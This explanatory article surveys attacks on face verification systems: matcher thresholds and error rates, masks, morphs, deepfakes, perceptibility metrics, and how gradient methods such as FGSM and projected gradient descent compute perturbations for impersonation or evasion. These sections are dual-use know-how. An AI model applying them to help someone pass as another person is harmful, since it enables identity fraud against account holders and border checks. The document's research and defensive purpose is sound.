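# Attacks on face verification: fooling the machine matcher and fooling the human examiner

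## How a face is checked against a claimed identity

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two face images show the same person. One image usually comes from an identity document or account record, and the other from a camera in front of the person claiming that identity. Border agencies use it at passport gates, banks use it to open accounts online, and passport offices use it to stop one person from collecting documents under several names. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes this one-to-one comparison, which confirms or refuses a claimed identity, from face identification, which searches for one face among many records.

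Software makes the decision in some of these places and a person does in others, but often both are involved. The software, called a *matcher*, compares two face images and returns a similarity score. Matchers are now neural networks trained on large numbers of photographs. The person, called an *examiner*, compares faces or inspects photographs as part of an identity check, as a passport clerk or border officer does. An attacker may have to fool the matcher, the examiner or both, and an image that fools one may not fool the other. Researchers have tried several kinds of image, including photographs with small computed changes (*adversarial perturbations*), synthetic faces generated to match somebody else, and *morphs*, which combine the faces of two or more people in one image.

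### A traveller and a bank customer

The check of a traveller's identity begins at the passport office, often years before the journey. The applicant uploads a photograph, hands in a print, or has a clerk take the picture. An examiner judges whether the photograph shows the applicant. The office may also run a matcher over the photographs it already holds, to find applicants who have a passport under another name. It then stores the accepted photograph on the passport's chip as an ordinary image file, with a digital signature that makes any later change to the file detectable.

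At an automated border gate, a reader copies the photograph from the chip and checks the signature, a camera photographs the traveller, and a matcher compares the two pictures. The gate opens if the matcher's score is high enough. At a staffed desk, an officer compares the face with the photograph by eye, sometimes with a matcher's result on the screen. When a gate refuses a traveller, an officer normally takes over. Accepted travellers get no such second check, so an impostor who gets past the matcher may never meet an examiner at the border.

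A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the file since the passport office signed it, but not whose face the file shows. If the office accepted a bad photograph, every later reader will still find it correctly signed.

A bank customer proving her identity remotely photographs her identity card with her phone, then points the camera at her own face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this procedure identity proofing. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides the procedure into stages. The service identifies the single individual the claim refers to, checks that the document is genuine and its details accurate, confirms that the applicant is the document's rightful owner, and enrols her as a subscriber.

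Face verification is part of the stage that links the applicant to the document. According to Rolling Thunder Security, a website that summarises the guideline, either a trained operator or an automated system compares the applicant with the photograph on the document. Temoshok and colleagues set separate requirements for remote sessions with and without a member of staff. Without one, the matcher's result is final unless the service sends doubtful cases to staff afterwards. In supervised sessions, an operator can watch the applicant throughout and inspect her face for signs of a fake, according to NIST's *A.7 Biometrics Collection*, which accompanied the previous edition of the guidelines.

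The bank may keep the picture from this session, or the numbers the matcher derived from it, as the reference for later logins. The customer is therefore enrolled after the first check, rather than before it as the traveller is. If an impostor passes the bank's first check, the impostor's face can become the account's reference.

### From a photograph to a score

Kilany and Mahfouz describe the software side as a pipeline. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, and uses them to bring the face into a standard position. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known deep-learning matcher, from 98.87 to 99.63 percent, which removed about two thirds of its errors. Some systems also generate a frontal view from a face turned to the side.

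A neural network then turns the face into a *template* (many papers call it an *embedding*), a fixed-length list of typically several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network so that photographs of one person yield similar templates and photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones. This is hard because pose, lighting, expression, age and obstructions such as glasses can greatly change how a person looks in a photograph. Two templates are similar if, treated as vectors, they point in nearly the same direction. The individual numbers don't correspond to everyday measurements such as the width of a nose.

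Recent matchers scale every template to length one and compare two templates by *cosine similarity*, as Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, explain. Templates of length one all lie on the surface of a sphere, though one with several hundred dimensions instead of three. For templates a and b with d numbers each, the score is the cosine of the angle θ between them:

s(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d = cos θ

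If each template had only two numbers, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) would score 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Templates that point the same way score 1, those at right angles score 0, and those that point in opposite directions score −1.

The *threshold* is the lowest score that the matcher accepts as a match. Suppose the threshold is about 0.342, the cosine of 70 degrees. The matcher accepts a pair of photographs that scores 0.50, because their templates are 60 degrees apart, and rejects a pair that scores 0.20, because their templates are about 78 degrees apart. A pair that scores 0.35 passes, just as a pair that scores 0.95 does. The templates that match an enrolled template therefore fill a cap of the sphere that extends 70 degrees from it in every direction. Any image whose template falls in that cap will pass, whatever the image looks like to a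 person.

A seventy-degree limit is stricter than it may seem, because two random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost always meet at close to a right angle. With 512 numbers per template, the scores of random pairs would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.044. But people resemble one another, so templates of real faces are not random directions, and engineers set the threshold from measured errors.

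### Two errors, one threshold

The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that a matcher wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, write both as functions of the threshold T, and neither number means anything until somebody has fixed T:

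FMR(T) = different-person comparisons with s ≥ T, divided by all different-person comparisons

FNMR(T) = same-person comparisons with s < T, divided by all same-person comparisons

Suppose four same-person comparisons score 0.71, 0.62, 0.50 and 0.35, and four different-person comparisons score 0.38, 0.20, 0.08 and −0.05. At T = 0.342, the matcher accepts all four same-person pairs but also the different-person pair at 0.38, so the FNMR is zero and the FMR is one in four. Raising T to 0.40 removes the false match, but the matcher then rejects the same-person pair at 0.35, so the FMR is zero and the FNMR is one in four. No threshold removes both errors, because one different-person pair scores higher than one same-person pair, but a better network can separate the two groups of scores.

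Testers usually fix the FMR, find the threshold that produces it, and then report the FNMR at that threshold. NIST runs the best-known tests of this kind. They were called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until NIST split them into FRTE, for identity verification, and FATE, for image analysis. The default FMR of the one-to-one test is 0.000001, or one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade-press report from March 2026.

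The most recent figures come second-hand from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* by Neurotechnology, a company that competes in the test. The company took them from NIST's results on 19 October 2026, when NIST's table listed 451 algorithms, one per developer. Three of the six scenarios use the one-in-a-million setting, and the other three use one in 100,000.

| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
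| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visa portrait and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa portrait and border photograph, head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two police mugshots, 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

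The first row is closest to the case of a traveller at the gate. Out of 10,000 genuine travellers, the best matcher would turn away 14 and the median one 78. Much of the difference between rows is due to the pictures. Visa portraits are mostly sharp and frontal. Operators take the border photographs with webcams, under time pressure and sometimes against strong background light. An unattended automatic camera takes the kiosk photographs, and many show the face tilted downward. Even the best matcher rejects 334 in 10,000 genuine users on the kiosk photographs, even though the FMR is ten times higher than in the first row.

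NIST calculates these rates by comparing photographs of different people, who are of the same gender in all six scenarios but are not trying to pass for one another. An attacker is trying, so an FMR of one in a million is not an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success.

Not every deployment uses a threshold as strict as one in a million. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* covered a draft of NIST's identity guidelines that tightened the required FMR from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, still a hundred times looser. Kim and colleagues found that earlier research on impersonation attacks mostly used settings around 1 in 1,000. When they reran one earlier attack against a matcher at an estimated one-in-a-million threshold, about 0.2 percent of the attack images succeeded, but their own improved attack succeeded in 33 to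 89 percent of cases on open-source matchers at that setting. An *attack success rate*, the share of attack images that get the result the attacker wanted, is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and a strict threshold alone is not a sufficient defence.

### What attackers want and what they know

*Impersonation* is a deliberate false match, in which the matcher accepts one person as a chosen other person. A thief needs it to get into the bank customer's account. *Evasion* is a deliberate false non-match, in which the matcher fails to recognise a person. Someone who already holds a passport and applies for a second one under a new name needs evasion, because the passport office may compare the new photograph with the old one. In the worked example, impersonation requires an angle of 70 degrees or less to the victim's template, and evasion requires an angle of more than 70 degrees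 to the attacker's own enrolled template.

Evasion gives the attacker more freedom, since any direction away from the enrolled template will do. Kilany and Mahfouz note that, in general, causing one particular wrong answer is harder than causing just any wrong answer. They call a person's attempt to avoid recognition *obfuscation*, while NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, uses *evasion* for any altered input that changes a deployed model's output.

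Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST defines a *white-box* attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and the design of the model. Companies rarely publish their matchers' parameters, so white-box experiments mainly show the worst case. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally, but may be able to submit images and see the results. NIST places a range of *gray-box* attacks in between, such as those where the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its parameters.

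A black-box attacker can still compute an attack if he has another network to compute it on, called a *surrogate model*. He prepares the image against the surrogate and then tries it on the real target. If it works there too, the attack *transfers*. The target's responses also matter. Kim and colleagues note that commercial face-comparison services typically return a confidence score for each submitted picture without disclosing how they calculate it. An attacker learns much less from a border gate, which either opens or stays shut.

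### Four places where an attack can enter

Where an attack image enters the system largely determines who looks at it and how much control the attacker keeps over its pixels. The earliest entry point is the enrolled photograph. A manipulated picture in a passport or an account record becomes the reference for every later comparison, which is how a morph works. The picture has to get past the passport office, where an examiner may have time to study it, but at the gate the attacker can present a real, unaltered face.

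In a *presentation attack*, the attacker puts an object in front of the camera, such as a printed photograph, a screen replaying a video, a mask or patterned glasses. The lens, lighting and distance affect how the object looks in the captured image, and an officer standing nearby may well notice a mask or a sheet of paper.

An *injection attack* bypasses the camera. The attacker feeds prepared video, such as a deepfake (synthetic footage of another person's face), into the data stream in place of live pictures, so there is no prop for a bystander to notice. Injection is a bigger worry for the bank than for the border agency, because the bank's customers use their own phones and the agency owns the gate. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the current revision of NIST's guidelines introduced requirements for detecting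 such attacks.

Some services accept an uploaded still image, which lets an attacker set the value of every pixel in the file. Uploads therefore suit adversarial perturbations, which may be too faint to survive being printed and photographed, although the service may still resize or compress the file. An upload can also determine the enrolled photograph. If a passport office accepts a photograph that an applicant uploads herself, that file becomes the one enrolled.

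## What it means to fool a matcher and what it means to fool a person

An attack fools a matcher when it puts the similarity score at or above the threshold for pictures of two different people, or below it for pictures of the same person. The correct side of the threshold depends on who is really in the pictures, which the matcher has no access to.

Some wrong matches in a test of an attack would have happened without it. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) used an image generator, in *DiffAttack*, to alter photographs so that four research matchers would accept each one as a chosen other person. They report an average success rate of 84.86 percent at a threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100. At that threshold, the matchers already accepted the unaltered photographs as the target in 4.31 percent of comparisons on average, and in 13.6 percent for one matcher on one set of celebrity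 portraits.

An examiner has to judge both identity (whether this is the same person) and authenticity (whether the photograph, or the face at the desk, is genuine). A matcher addresses only identity. It computes a score for any face it receives, real or fake, so a service that wants to check authenticity automatically has to add separate software, called a detector.

Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (2020), in *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, asked 54 visitors at the London Science Museum to play passport officers and check a "traveller" who stood two metres away in a realistic silicone mask. Some passports showed a real man who resembled the mask, and the others showed the traveller wearing it. Only 8 percent of visitors accepted the mask as a match for the real man's photograph, while 82 percent accepted the photograph of the mask. When asked whether there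 was any other reason to refuse him entry, 13 percent mentioned a mask. A checklist that included disguise brought the total to 12 of the 54 visitors, though another table in the paper has 36 percent ticking the disguise box, which is hard to reconcile with that count. Even after reading about mask fraud, 10 percent judged that he wasn't wearing a mask.

Being good at judging whether two photographs show the same person didn't help people notice the disguise. On a standard test of this skill, with 40 pairs of strangers' photographs, the 12 people who noticed the disguise averaged 83 percent and the other 42 averaged 81 percent. Twelve is a small group, so the experiment could have missed a modest link.

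The mask therefore did well on authenticity and badly on identity. A crude face swap, in which software pastes one person's face over another's, can have the opposite result, where a viewer recognises the face but also sees that it was pasted on.

### Four outcomes

The table below sorts six kinds of impersonation by their usual result. "Examiner" refers only to whether a human examiner judges that the attack image or face shows the same person as a reference photograph of the person being impersonated.

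| | Matcher accepts the false identity | Matcher rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examiner accepts the false identity | Morph; face swap | Lookalike |
| Examiner rejects it | Perturbed photograph; patterned eyeglasses | Realistic silicone mask |

A perturbed photograph still looks like the attacker, so an examiner who compares it with a photograph of the victim will see two different people, even though the matcher matches them. This helps only if the examiner makes that comparison. A passport clerk who compares the perturbed photograph with the attacker in front of her will correctly conclude that they are the same person. She will probably also mistake the altered photograph for an authentic one, because it looks ordinary.

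Eyeglasses printed with a pattern that misleads the network leave most of the wearer's face in view, so they belong in the same cell. How people would react to them is less certain. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) counts them among the attacks that often leave visible artefacts, but a viewer may find the glasses odd without suspecting an attack.

Morphs sit in the top left cell because they resemble every contributor, though people's error rates vary considerably between experiments. Face swaps are there because they are meant to show the victim's features. The best-known experiments on people and face swaps tested how well people judge authenticity, so the placement of face swaps in the examiner's row is based more on that purpose than on measurement.

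The lookalike is the most debatable entry. In *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations*, Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022) cite their own earlier test on 400 pairs of unrelated lookalikes collected from the web. At a threshold where matchers accepted 0.1 percent of random pairs, they accepted about 30 percent of the lookalikes. That is 300 times the rate for random pairs, but the matchers still rejected roughly seven lookalike pairs in ten. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) describes an experiment in which four recognition tools accepted handpicked lookalikes at very high rates. On that evidence, the lookalike would move one cell to the left.

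Rathgeb and colleagues trace the human side of this distinction to a 2011 study in which 50 people did little better than guess, except with faces they knew. People can do much better when they know what to look for. *Twin identification over viewpoint change* (Parde, Strehle and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which viewers had to tell pairs of identical twins from pairs of photographs of one person. They were right 79 percent of the time after a two-second look and 93 percent when they had longer.

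Parde and colleagues tested 87 students and a neural network on the same 120 pairs, a third of them twins. The network did at least as well as every student in all but one condition. Its similarity scores also correlated with the students' ratings in six of nine types of pair, with coefficients between 0.38 and 0.63. People and networks therefore partly agree about which unaltered faces look alike. An attacker who uses a lookalike relies on that agreement, while one who perturbs a photograph makes the network and the person disagree.

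Photos of lookalikes need no editing, and lookalikes aren't rare. In another study that Parde and colleagues review, 6,153 of 15,455 people in a photograph collection had at least one potential lookalike, meaning that a network scored the two people as at least as similar as an average pair of identical twins. Rathgeb and colleagues point out that an innocent person may match a lookalike on a watchlist, so this kind of false match doesn't require an attacker.

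The silicone mask is in the bottom right cell partly because of the 8 percent result from the museum. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews a test of two commercial matchers against masks custom-made for eight people. In the worst case, a matcher accepted 28.2 percent of the masks at a threshold that let through 0.1 percent of ordinary impostors. At a stricter threshold, which let through 0.01 percent of ordinary impostors, the matchers stopped the masks.

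There is evidence against this placement too. Earlier mask experiments in the same review found matchers highly vulnerable. The museum mask was a stock model, not a copy of the passport holder's face, so 8 percent may understate what a tailored mask could do. Robertson and colleagues describe a young man who disguised himself with a mask as an elderly man whose passport he had stolen. He passed several identity checks at Hong Kong airport and boarded a flight to Canada. The fraud came to light when he took the mask off on board.

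Masks are better suited to evasion, where the wearer only has to look unlike himself. *Hyper-realistic face masks* (Sanders, Ueda and colleagues, 2017) mentions criminal cases in which police pursued suspects of a different race or age from the offender.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers on face attacks often call a change imperceptible, a word that covers at least three claims. A change is invisible if a viewer with both the original and the altered picture can't tell which is which. It is inconspicuous if the viewer can see it but takes it for makeup, a shadow or a bad camera. An attack is convincing if the viewer believes the face is someone else's.

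The museum mask was inconspicuous, but 90 percent of visitors said it was a mask when asked. Robertson and colleagues also describe criminals who wore a convincing mask of a French minister on video calls to business leaders and defrauded companies of 80 million euros.

If nobody can tell the altered picture from the attacker's own photograph, nobody will take it for a picture of the victim. Yet authors move from claiming that an alteration is invisible to claiming that the result is convincing. In *DiffAttack*, Ahmadieh and Karimian aim to make images "visually indistinguishable" from the source photograph, but later praise the results because they "successfully mimic diverse targets".

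Some attacks need none of the three, because an uploaded picture's appearance doesn't matter if no person ever looks at it. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a survey of 40 industry workers, recruited anonymously online, who worried more about visible attacks that work than about invisible ones. This is a small sample of opinion, but most academic research has the opposite priority.

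### Pixel limits and image-quality scores

Researchers usually support the claim that a change is "imperceptible" with a number calculated from the image files. The simplest is a limit on how much any pixel's colour values may change. These values run from 0 to 255, so under a limit of 8/255 each can rise or fall by at most eight levels.

Other authors average the change over the whole picture. Li, Khalil and colleagues, in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, define imperceptible as raising no suspicion in observers, but measure it as the root mean square error (RMSE), which they get by squaring the change in each colour value, averaging the squares and taking the square root. They judged from sample images of one attacker that noise becomes easy to see above an RMSE of about 2. That judgement matters because raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 increased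 the share of other people the average attacker in their experiments could impersonate from 10.4 percent to about 40 percent.

The *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) is the same error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, with higher values for smaller changes:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

Brightening every pixel of a portrait by 10 levels gives an RMSE of 10 and a PSNR of about 28 decibels. Darkening only 1 percent of the original pixels by 100 levels, in the shape of a small moustache, gives the same RMSE and PSNR. Hardly anyone would remark on the brightening, but everyone would see the moustache.

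Three other scores are common. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) uses features extracted by a neural network to compare a collection of altured images with a collection of real ones. Because it compares collections, it can't be used to judge whether a particular picture would pass. LPIPS measures the distance between two images in the features of a trained network. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (2026) measures imperceptibility with LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM. LPIPS uses a network in place of a human viewer, which is a drawback in a field that studies how the two differ.

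*DiffAttack* shows that image-quality scores are weak evidence of what a person would notice. Ahmadieh and Karimian write that their images are indistinguishable from genuine photographs to the human eye, and support this with FID, PSNR, SSIM and example pictures. Of the six methods they compare, theirs has the best SSIM but ranks fifth on both FID and PSNR. An older method, TIP-IM, has the best PSNR, but they describe its results as obviously manipulated to a human observer. If they are right, an attack can have the best PSNR and still be easy to see. DiffAttack's PSNR of 24.54 decibels corresponds to an RMSE of about 15, far above the level of 2 at which Li and colleagues could see noise. Smooth changes in shading may well be harder to notice than speckle of the same size, but only a test with human viewers could confirm this.

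Their companion paper, *Adv-TGD*, argues for imperceptibility in the same way, and neither describes a trial with human viewers.

### Trials with people

Some papers on altered images test how visible the changes are to people, and the results show why a pixel limit can't replace such tests. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which covers attacks on models that describe images, not face matching, compared four methods under the same limit of 16 levels per pixel. Ten people each saw 40 images, were told that half were altered, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84 percent of one method's images, 54 percent of another's and about 30 percent of each of the other two. All 40 images were altered, so these figures rank the methods but don't measure how often people detect the changes. Still, changes within the same pixel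 limit can evidently differ a lot in how visible they are.

In a separate test that did include untouched images, participants flagged 42 percent of the best method's pictures at a limit of 16 and 27.4 percent at a limit of 8. They also misjudged more of the untouched images at the lower limit, which suggests they were guessing more often.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that volunteers picked out the altered face photograph 60.8 percent of the time at a limit of 8/255, and that images at 4/255 were indistinguishable. The alterations were meant to stop people from training an image generator on somebody's photographs, so a change that fools a matcher under the same limit could be easier or harder to see.

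Results also depend on who views the images and what they compare them with. In *IAP* (2025), a paper on hiding adversarial patches, 28 people with a background in machine learning looked at pairs of clean and attacked images. They identified the attacked image in 4.2 percent of pairs for the new method and 94.5 percent for an older one. The low figure is good evidence that the new method's patches are invisible, because most of the viewers knew about such attacks and the clean image was shown beside the attacked one.

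*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) used a shorter viewing time and no side-by-side comparison. Participants saw each face for two seconds on a 27-inch monitor, then rated its artefacts from 1 (certainly none) to 5 (strong, over the entire region). Each participant rated 25 original images and 25 images from each of three attacks. These ratings measure image quality, and a viewer can notice an artefact without suspecting fraud.

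All of these trials test whether a picture looks altered, so even a flawless result would not establish whose face it shows.

### People and algorithms on deepfakes

Researchers have studied the authenticity question most directly with deepfake videos. Korshunov and Marcel (2020), in *Deepfake detection*, compared people with detection software on the same videos. They chose 60 face-swapped videos and the 60 originals from a database Facebook had released for a public competition. They sorted the fakes into five groups of 12 by how easy they thought the flaws were to spot. Sixty staff and students at their research institute each watched 40 of the videos and answered "real", "fake" or "I do not know". After the researchers dropped five inattentive participants, each video had about 19 answers.

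People's answers were correct 82.2 percent of the time for original videos, 71.1 percent for fakes labelled easy, and only 24.5 percent for the most convincing fakes, even though everyone knew that some of the videos were fake. Few people chose "I do not know", so most of the wrong answers were confident.

The software consisted of two network designs, each trained once on a Google collection of fakes and once on a collection called Celeb-DF. Korshunov and Marcel scored both the people and the networks by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" rating than a randomly chosen original. Guessing gives 50 percent. On test videos from the collection it was trained on, each network scored almost 100 percent. On the 120 new videos, the human participants scored 87.47 percent, and all the networks scored lower.

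The networks also did worst on fakes that people found easy to spot, and some of them caught fakes that fooled most people. Korshunov and Marcel concluded that human and machine perception of these videos don't correlate. The evidence for this is limited, because they tested only two network designs on 60 hand-picked fakes, and the videos were unlike the networks' training material, a known weakness of such software. The conclusion is also about detectors, which judge whether a video is fake. The matcher that Parde and colleagues tested on twins, which judged whether two images showed the same person, did agree with people to some extent.

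The closest later comparison, *Unmasking Illusions* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2024), reversed the ranking of people above software. It tested people and five detectors on the same 40 videos with sound. All five detectors did significantly better than the people, who also overestimated their own ability. Both studies predate today's image and video generators.

Still images give people even less information. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, showed each participant 20 faces drawn from 50 real photographs and 50 synthetic ones. Accuracy was only just above chance, and none of the simple aids they tried improved it significantly. Physical fakes are somewhat easier to detect. Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019), in *More human than human*, asked people to tell photographs of silicone masks from photographs of real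 faces. Participants were wrong 33 percent of the time after half a second and 20 percent of the time without a time limit.

### When the altered face looks like the target

Li and colleagues remark that an attacker who could change her picture without limit could certainly impersonate anyone. In the extreme case, she changes every pixel until the picture is identical to a photograph of her victim. The matcher compares it with another photograph of the victim and correctly reports a match, because both images show the victim. The claim that the picture shows the person who submitted it is false.

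A printed photograph held up to a camera works the same way. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* cites success rates above 90 percent for printed photographs and replayed videos, and notes that matchers that are better at recognising genuine users seem more vulnerable to these attacks. The matcher compares the faces correctly, but the system fails to check whether the face presented to the camera is a live person's or an image.

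Whether the matcher is wrong can depend on whether we mean the person in the picture or the person making the claim. With small perturbations, the matcher is wrong about both, because the picture still shows the attacker, who also made the claim. If the attacker's face is completely replaced with the target's, the matcher is right about the picture but wrong about the person making the claim. Between these cases, there may be no fact about whose face the picture shows, only facts about how someone made it and differing opinions about whom it resembles.

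Recent attacks fall in this middle range. In *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian write that the source face gradually takes on the target's structural features over 65 optimisation steps. The changes affect the jawline, the eye shape and the apparent depth of the face. The method succeeds in 85.9 percent of comparisons on average, again at an FMR of 1 in 100. Such an image may be an adversarial example, which only the matcher accepts as the target, or in effect a face swap.

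An experiment with human viewers could decide between the two. The experimenter would show them the altered picture beside another photograph of the source person, and separately beside one of the target, and ask each time whether both pictures show the same person. Some unaltered pairs would be mixed in to measure ordinary mistakes. If viewers see the source in a picture that the matcher accepts as the target, the attack belongs in the bottom left cell of the table. If they also see the target, it belongs in the top left cell, and a second examiner would be no more likely than the first to catch it by comparing faces.

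## Small image changes that mislead a face matcher

An attacker who alters a photograph to mislead a matcher has to move the photograph's template. Almost any edit moves it a little, but it is hard to find one that moves it far enough in a useful direction while leaving the picture nearly unchanged. Researchers treat this search as an optimisation problem.

### The attack as an optimisation

Let x be the photograph the attacker alters, written as a list of pixel colour values between 0 and 1, and let r be the reference photograph the matcher compares it with. The network f turns each into a template, and s(f(x), f(r)) is their similarity score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on face matchers, define impersonation and evasion as opposite versions of one problem. In terms of the score, the attacker looks for an altered photograph x′ as follows:

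Impersonation: make s(f(x′), f(r)) as large as possible, where r shows the victim

Evasion: make s(f(x′), f(r)) as small as possible, where r shows the attacker

In both cases: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The symbol ε (epsilon) denotes the most that any value may change. Yang and colleagues use the squared distance between templates instead of the score. For templates of length one, that distance equals 2 − 2s, where s is the score, so reducing the distance is the same as raising the score. Many papers call evasion "dodging", and some present it as privacy protection because people can use it on photographs of themselves before posting them.

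To find a good x′, the attacker needs to know how the score responds to each pixel value. The *gradient*, written ∇ₓs, contains, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. A computer can calculate the gradient by working backwards from the score to the pixels. This calculation requires the network's parameters, so the basic attack is a white-box attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient once. For impersonation it is:

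x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓs)

The sign function turns every positive number into +1 and every negative number into −1, so each pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the score. For evasion, the attacker subtracts this change instead of adding it.

The gradient is only exact at the starting photograph, and may be wrong after the image has changed. The iterated version takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

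xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓs(f(xₜ), f(r))))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, x₀ is the original, and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, the clip function puts it back at the limit. This operation is called a projection, so the method is known as projected gradient descent. With α = 1/255 and ε = 8/255, a pixel value can rise for three steps and then fall if the gradient changes sign, a correction the one-step method can't make.

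Other methods look for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer. Kilany and Mahfouz describe DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and shifts the image towards it. Another method in their survey ranks pixels by their influence on the result and changes only the most influential ones.

### Many tiny changes add up

A toy example shows how changes this small can matter. Many matchers take a face image of 112 × 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 37,632 values in total. Suppose the score depends linearly on these values, each with a sensitivity of 0.001, positive or negative. Raising one value across its full range, from 0 to 1, would then change the score by only 0.001.

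Now change every value by 2/255, each in the direction that raises the score. One value contributes about 0.0000078, and all of them together contribute:

37,632 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.295

If the attacker's photograph scored 0.10 with the victim's before the change, it now scores 0.395, above the threshold of 0.342. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.0015, which is the contribution of one value times the square root of 37,632.

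| Change to each pixel value | Change in the score | New score | Accepted at 0.342? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 level of 255, chosen signs | +0.148 | 0.248 | No |
| 2 levels, chosen signs | +0.295 | 0.395 | Yes |
| 2 levels, random signs | about ±0.0015 | about 0.10 | No |

Random noise would have to be about 160 times stronger for its typical effect to cross the threshold. Each value would have to change by about 318 levels, which is more than the 255 the scale allows.

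Goodfellow and colleagues generalize this sum. If an image has n values, the output's average sensitivity to them is m, and each value changes by ε in the direction that raises the output, then the output grows by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of values, even though no value changes by more than ε. This explains why a change too faint to notice can have a large effect, while ordinary camera noise of the same strength usually has almost none.

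For a simple linear model, the one-step method gives the exact worst-case change. In a test on such a model, trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, so the change was visible, though people can still read such digits easily. Another experiment tested whether a network would learn to resist the attack if it was trained on digits with random noise added. It still misread 86 to 90 percent of the attacked digits, about the same as a network trained without noise.

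### Where real networks depart from the sum

If the attacker changes each value by eight levels, the sum in the toy example predicts a score of 1.28, but a cosine can't exceed 1. In a real matcher, the score must level off, and the sensitivities differ between pixels and change as the image changes.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on image classifiers. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of possible images and bend at the borders between them. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its attacked version would lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones, and the networks bent more often along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result rules out the strict version, but a line made of many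 short straight pieces can still climb fairly steadily, which is enough for the toy sum to be roughly right for small changes.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also found behaviour that a linear model would not produce. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the match with that gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. But when they started the iterated method from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended at many different perturbations that were almost equally damaging. Their tests used digits and small photographs of objects, but if face matchers behave similarly, an attacker's choice of starting point matters little.

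Yang and colleagues tested 15 ordinarily trained matchers and found that the training methods that gave the highest accuracy on unaltered photographs did not make the matchers substantially more robust to attacks. Network design mattered more, and larger networks usually resisted attacks better.

A deployed matcher detects and aligns the face in a photograph before the network receives it, a step the toy example leaves out. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how 13 attacks meant to protect people's photographs had been tested. Among the attacks published after 2021 whose evaluations they could read, none was tested with this step. Most evaluations instead shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size or cropped it to a box around the face.

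Researchers computed perturbations for 1,000 portraits with a variant of the iterated method, at a limit of 16/255, and tested them on networks they had not used to compute the attack. Evasion succeeded for 54.8 percent of photographs when they shrank the whole image, but for 24.4 percent when they put the same files through detection, alignment and cropping. In a separate test, they shifted the software's sampling points by half a pixel of the shrunken image, and success against one matcher fell from 66 to 10.5 percent.

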